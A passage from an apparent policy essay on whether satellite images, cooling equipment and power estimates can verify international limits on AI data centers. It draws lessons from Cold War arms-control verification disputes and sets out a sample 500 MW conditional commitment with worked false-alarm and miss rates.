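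The limit would also let the largest legal sites do more over time. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year for two years, a site with 1.11 million H100e could do training that would take about 40 million today, twice as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The limit would still stop one side from building a site ten times as large as the other's, so it would restrain a race for the largest cluster better than it would keep AI below a fixed level of capability.

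Small clusters may benefit less from new algorithms than the table assumes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assume equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to test whether gains vary. This concern is weaker for a cluster of 31,000 H100e, which could still perform nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

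Faster research would matter more. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. If that meant two years of efficiency gains in one, the rate would rise from 6-fold to 36-fold a year. But other developers don't get Anthropic's methods immediately, so their clusters would become more productive later.

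### What goes on inside

Chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. The outside of a building therefore can't show how its owner divides the work, and the available estimates come from company accounts and disclosures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, covers Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the other companies:

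| Company | Period | Estimated use of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half R&D, half serving users |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | mostly R&D, less than a third serving users |
| Google | 2025 | roughly half for Google DeepMind's research and models, the rest for cloud customers and other products |
| Meta | 2025 | roughly half for its AI lab, much of the rest for recommending posts and advertisements |

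The estimates for Google and Meta involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind's share could plausibly be from a third to two thirds.

Most R&D compute goes to work other than a single big training run. By Ostrovsky's figures, OpenAI's final run used less than a quarter of its R&D compute. If that was also true in 2025, the final run used less than an eighth of the company's total compute. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A site with a million H100e could be doing one enormous run, dozens of GPT-4-sized runs or thousands of small tests, and thermal images would not show which.

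The developer using a cluster can also change without altering the building. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. An analyst who credited both sites entirely to xAI would have overestimated xAI's computing power and underestimated Anthropic's. A single site may also hold only part of a developer's computing power. At the end of 2025 Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total.

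Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how developers allocate compute, and that outside evaluators with access to internal data should monitor the figures. Images of a cluster can't show this allocation, and the evaluators could monitor it only at developers willing to give them access.

### What an observer can conclude from size

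An observer who knows a site's computing capacity can calculate the most operations it could perform in a given time. For Colossus 2, that is about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. This is a good upper limit on the computation done at the site, but the owner may do more by connecting several sites. The figure is a much weaker limit on the AI's capability, because the same number of operations will produce a better model next year.

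Growth in size is also good evidence of where a company or country is spending its money. OpenAI's data center power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, a major expansion. That growth could reflect more users as well as more research, so it doesn't show that the models improved at the same rate.

A cluster's size can't show that a particular model exists. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The latest scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic could have trained it in buildings that analysts had already photographed and measured, and the analysts would have had no way to tell.

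## Using physical signals to trigger or check an agreement

A cluster's size is a weak guide to the AI inside it, so an agreement that relied on physical signs would have to limit the clusters themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar agreements on missiles and nuclear tests, and for years monitored compliance almost entirely from a distance. This worked fairly well for limits on objects a satellite could count, but badly for a limit on the size of nuclear explosions, which each side could only estimate.

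### The 1972 rules

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted each country to two missile-defense areas with at most 100 launchers in each. The two governments were to monitor each other with national technical means, mainly satellites. Article XII prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing things from them. Another agreement signed the same day, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, applied the same monitoring rules to a freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

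The concealment rule did not require either country to change its current construction practices. A similar exception would weaken an agreement on data centers. Amazon's standard buildings already have no obvious fans outside, so a country could adopt that design everywhere and call it normal practice.

Both agreements limited large, fixed objects. Satellites could count missile silos, for example, but not missiles in a warehouse. The missile-defense treaty also counted launchers and radars that were still under construction, and it allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers inside the Soviet border. The images showed where the radar stood but did not settle the argument about its purpose. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the violation only in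 1989.

The treaty had created a Standing Consultative Commission for such arguments, where the two governments could discuss ambiguous situations and volunteer information. Either government could leave the treaty with six months' notice. The United States did so in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Six months' notice would give less protection in an AI agreement, since xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days.

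The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what governments have told it and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). The images can give grounds for suspicion, but inspectors need access to the site to resolve it. In 1993, after seeing American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

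### The 150-kiloton dispute

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries began observing it in 1976, although the US Senate had not approved it. American agencies estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The method, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, depended on one equation:

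Wave magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The correction was necessary because hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. Without it, a Soviet test looked much larger than it was. The Nevada formula had similarly overestimated a 1965 American test in Alaska, giving 300 kilotons when the yield was 80.

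In 1976 the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests far above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. The next year the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made false accusations more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

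Those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating thought even this correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes it as Carter's way to avoid confronting Moscow. By its account, the correction made tests of about 300 kilotons count as legal, and within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at what looked like twice the limit. By contrast, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that analysts had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests, and wrongly alleged cheating, because they had not properly allowed for the difference between the test sites.

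The evidence favors Evernden and Marsh. The Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. All of these estimates were within the scatter expected from legal tests, and the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later article is not independent support for it. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons and had little reason to want tighter limits, reached the same conclusion in 1987.

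Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. They rated the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two in 95% of cases. The Defense Department told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less. The chance of three such tests in a row all being estimated that low was about 1 in 64,000, if their errors were independent.

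Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the real dispute was about whether to end nuclear testing. The agencies that judged whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further limits, so they had a reason to exaggerate doubts about verification. Paine also had a stake, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favored a test ban. But he and van der Vink also cite a senior Pentagon official from the other side, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving office, that some in the government welcomed the limitations of a new measuring technique because they would slow progress toward a full ban.

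### The settlement, and what it suggests for data centers

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of underground nuclear tests with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The blast crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. The administration expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods could do about as well once each side had calibrated them with a few explosions of known size.

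In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. CORRTEX readings for the American test in Nevada were 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. According to the Soviet press, Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. American officials said the test had been legal. Anyone applying the limit literally to the CORRTEX readings would have accused the United States of a violation.

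The two governments also exchanged data on past tests and agreed on new verification rules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the rules provided for seismic and on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and inspections of those planned above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on December 11, after the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test. Better measurements and the end of the Cold War both helped bring about ratification.

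Estimates of data center power are about as uncertain as the seismic estimates were. At the 95% confidence level used for nuclear tests, Epoch AI's power estimates have an uncertainty factor of about 1.7. The official factor for the seismic estimates was two, and most seismologists thought they could reduce it to 1.5 with newer methods. A limit in megawatts could therefore lead to the same kind of accusations.

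Calibration should help here too. Each government could let the other read the power meters at a few data centers of each common design, and both could then correct their formulas. Epoch AI has had very few such figures, so even ten would be a large improvement. The test ban also came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement could include a similar margin.

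### Remote signs in the AI proposals

Recent proposals for AI agreements mostly use satellite images to support declarations and inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods. Five need no permission from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five rely on inspections or on special features in the chips. Wasil and colleagues think the first five are a valuable starting point and could plausibly detect large sites. They also list ways to defeat these methods, such as building underground, pumping heat into a lake or placing a data center inside a power plant.

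*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives images an even smaller role. The six main layers of its plan are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images and open-source information are "less robust" supplements. This fits the plan's purpose of verifying what models and data the chips are using, which no photograph can show. However, satellites are already in orbit, whereas the layers that monitor the chips directly still need substantial research.

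The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft would give governments 120 days to move every set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into declared sites and submit a register of them. Governments would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A set of 16 H100s draws about 23 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect, so the draft has to rely on registers, inspectors and informants.

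Its authors think that sites with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect finding them to become quite difficult below 100, but none of these judgments has been tested.

The draft repeats the 1972 rules but drops the exception for current construction practices, which would close the loophole for buildings like Amazon's. It also defines national technical means to include cyber methods, so the rule against interference, read literally, might restrict a country's defenses against the other's hackers. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but the two governments would probably disagree about which methods qualify.

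*AI 2040: Plan A* also relies mainly on sales records and inspectors. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, points out that the plan's central assumption is that the most dangerous progress needs large data centers and scarce chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant that would restrict the supply of computing but let algorithms advance, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. Physical signs would matter more in that variant because building a large new site could itself be a violation. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan makes computing visible to governments without saying how they would decide what to do next. A conditional commitment would settle part of that decision in advance.

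*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence. Each state would threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects if they tried to use AI to dominate, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. Satellite images would help a state find a data center but wouldn't show whether its chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A false alarm would also be much more dangerous, because it could lead to an attack rather than a lapsed promise.

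None of these proposals is a government's official position, but two broader studies support preparing for agreements. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and reduce their security risks.

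### What makes a good trigger

A useful trigger has to appear early enough for the other country to respond, and it should be expensive to fake. It should also be equally visible in both countries. The signs that appear earliest are usually the easiest to fake:

| Sign | Usual time before start-up | Cost of faking it | Visible in both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | years | almost nothing | yes |
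| Grid request | years | low | mostly in the United States |
| Air permit application | months to years | low | mostly in the United States |
| Cleared land and foundations | one to two years | moderate | yes |
| Cooling equipment | months | high | yes, except in some designs |
| Waste heat | none | high, because it takes real power | probably, but with few public tests |

Announcements and grid requests are poor triggers because companies never build many of the projects they announce or request power for. If a large enough announcement could end a commitment, one company's promotional announcement might release a country from it. A government could also announce a giant project it did not intend to build, so that it could offer to cancel the project in negotiations.

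Cooling equipment is a better signal because a convincing fake would cost a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the land, buildings and utility works for 500 MW of IT power cost about $6 billion, even without chips. A state has much more reason to understate a site's size than to exaggerate it. To make a site look smaller, it could release waste heat into a river or use a building design with no visible fans.

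Any fixed limit encourages builders to stop just below it. Under the test ban, the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 were all nearly the same size, close to the 150-kiloton limit. That was legal, but with explosions so near the limit, random errors were bound to push some estimates over it. Data center developers could likewise build several 490 MW sites and link them to train one model.

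The two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to interpret the evidence. Epoch AI's estimates for a single building at Abilene differed by more than a third, and a government that wanted to get out of its commitment could pick the highest. The country bound by a conditional commitment also watches for the trigger, so it has the same conflict of interest that van der Vink and Paine found in the American agencies.

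### A sample commitment

Here is a short conditional commitment that tries to meet these standards. Country B would make the same promise in return.

1. Country A will not start up any new AI site with more than 500 MW of IT power unless Country B does so first.
2. Buildings less than 10 km apart with the same owner or main user count as one site. Sites already above the limit on the date of signing are exempt, but they may not grow.
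3. A site counts as started once its cooling equipment is in place, whether or not it contains chips.
4. If Country A estimates that a new site in Country B is over the limit, it must show Country B the images and the calculation. Country B has 14 days to reply and 30 days to admit inspectors, who may read the power meters and examine the electrical equipment.
5. If the inspectors find capacity for more than 500 MW, or Country B refuses to admit them, Country A may start up one site of the same size.

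The timetable is fast enough to detect a breach but may be too slow for an equal response. Cooling equipment can be in place months before a site starts running, so the 30-day process would usually end before then. But Country A would need about two years to build its own site, unless it had one in reserve. Clause 3 makes keeping a reserve site difficult, because a site with cooling equipment installed would count as a breach. Country A could prepare only the land, the grid connection and an empty building without risking a breach.

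Clause 3 works badly at sites with a lot of spare cooling. At Google's Omaha site, the visible cooling towers imply more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI lists. With the same proportion of spare cooling, a legal 225 MW site would look like a 500 MW one. The governments could avoid this by limiting cooling capacity instead, much as the 1972 agreement limited launchers rather than missiles. Analysts would then have one less quantity to guess, but builders would have to give up some spare equipment or computers.

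All the evidence needed to raise an alarm under clause 4 is visible from space, so China's lack of public permits would not give it an advantage. The governments would still need several image suppliers, because American companies have withheld images at the US government's request.

Clause 5 makes a false alarm less damaging because it releases Country A from its original promise only as far as needed to match what Country B has built. Without the clause, one mistaken estimate would end the promise entirely.

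The exemption in clause 2 would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each have more than four times the IT power of VNET's campus in Ulanqab, so under the exemption China would have to accept a permanent American lead in the size of single sites. If the exemption were removed, the United States would have to shut down or shrink its largest clusters. The commitment also doesn't limit the number of 490 MW sites, so the governments might need a second limit on total power. Better algorithms would soon let smaller sites do the same work, so the 500 MW figure would need regular revision.

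### False alarms and misses at a 500 MW limit

Epoch AI's margin, a factor of 1.4 for 80% of its figures, gives a rough idea of how often remote estimates would mislead the two governments. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. In a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, so:

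Standard deviation = ln(1.4) / 1.28 ≈ 0.26

The estimate for a legal 400 MW site exceeds the 500 MW limit if the log error is larger than ln(500/400) ≈ 0.22, or 0.85 standard deviations. This happens about 20% of the time. By the same method, an illegal 600 MW site looks legal about 24% of the time.

If most countries comply, these error rates can make most alarms false. Suppose a country has 20 legal sites of 400 MW each and one illegal site of 600 MW. An observer who raised an alarm at every estimate above 500 MW should expect about four false alarms and would have a 76% chance of catching the illegal site, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

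A more cautious observer could raise the alarm only at a higher estimate. To limit false alarms to 5% for a site exactly at the limit, the alarm line has to move 1.645 standard deviations above 500 MW:

500 MW × e^(1.645 × 0.26) ≈ 770 MW

That reduces false alarms at compliant sites but misses some large breaches. A site with 1,000 MW, twice the limit, would go undetected about 16% of the time. If a country built 20 sites exactly at the limit, at least one false alarm would still be likely.

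A second estimate with independent errors would reduce the problem. The average of two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.26/√2, or about 0.19, and the alarm line for the same 5% falls to about 680 MW.

| True IT power | Alarm: one estimate, line at 500 MW | Alarm: one estimate, line at 770 MW | Alarm: two estimates, line at 680 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 20% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 500 MW | 50% | 5% | 5% |
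| 600 MW | 76% | 17% | 25% |
| 750 MW | 94% | 46% | 70% |
| 1,000 MW | 99.6% | 84% | 98% |

With two estimates, an observer would miss the 1,000 MW site only 2% of the time but would still miss a 600 MW site three times out of four. Remote estimates would therefore be much more useful for catching large breaches than small ones.

The improvement depends on the estimates being wrong for different reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that combining two independent seismic methods would reduce a factor-of-two uncertainty to 1.6, and adding a third would reduce it to 1.5. Two analysts who count the same fans and use the same cooling model would gain much less by combining their estimates. If the two estimates shared half of their error variance, the alarm line would be about 730 MW, and the combined estimate for the 1,000 MW site would fall below it 8% of the time. A fan count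 and a substation comparison, like the one at Colossus 1, would be closer to independent.

Repeated images of one site do little to correct an estimate, because an analyst who mistakes one kind of cooling machine for another will repeat the mistake in every picture. The builder can also apply Epoch AI's published method to its own plans and see in advance what estimate they are likely to produce. A state that tested bombs above the limit, by contrast, could not predict the random error in the estimate of each explosion's size. Each test brought a new error, so the state's chance of escaping notice fell quickly as it kept testing.

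Calibration against metered sites would reduce these shared errors. If it brought estimates to within a factor of 1.3 in 95% of cases, as seismologists achieved in Nevada, the alarm line would fall to about 620 MW. An observer would then miss a 750 MW site about 8% of the time, compared with 54% for a single uncalibrated estimate. The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because they allow too little for gross mistakes like Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater in Wisconsin.

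An inspection helps more than a second estimate because Country A no longer has to prove a violation from the first estimate. Country A could ask for a visit whenever a single estimate exceeded 500 MW. A 1,000 MW site would then go undetected less than 1% of the time. If Country B had 25 legal sites of 400 MW, about five would get a needless visit. These visits would be a nuisance but would fit within the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. If Country A lowered the threshold to 400 MW, it would miss only 6% of 600 MW sites but would have to inspect about half of the legal 400 MW ones.

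Inspections work this way only if the suspected country can't block them. In the institute's draft, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore veto a visit to its own sites. The sample commitment avoids the veto by treating a refusal as a trigger. Country B could still refuse for an innocent reason, such as military secrets at the site. Country A would then be free to match the suspected site without learning what it was.

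Getting inspectors into data centers would be difficult in the United States as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the American data centers, that Congress controls legislation, and that courts would hear the owners' objections. A president who promised access within 30 days would need a law already in place to deliver it. Reading a power meter would reveal less than counting chips, so companies might resist it less.
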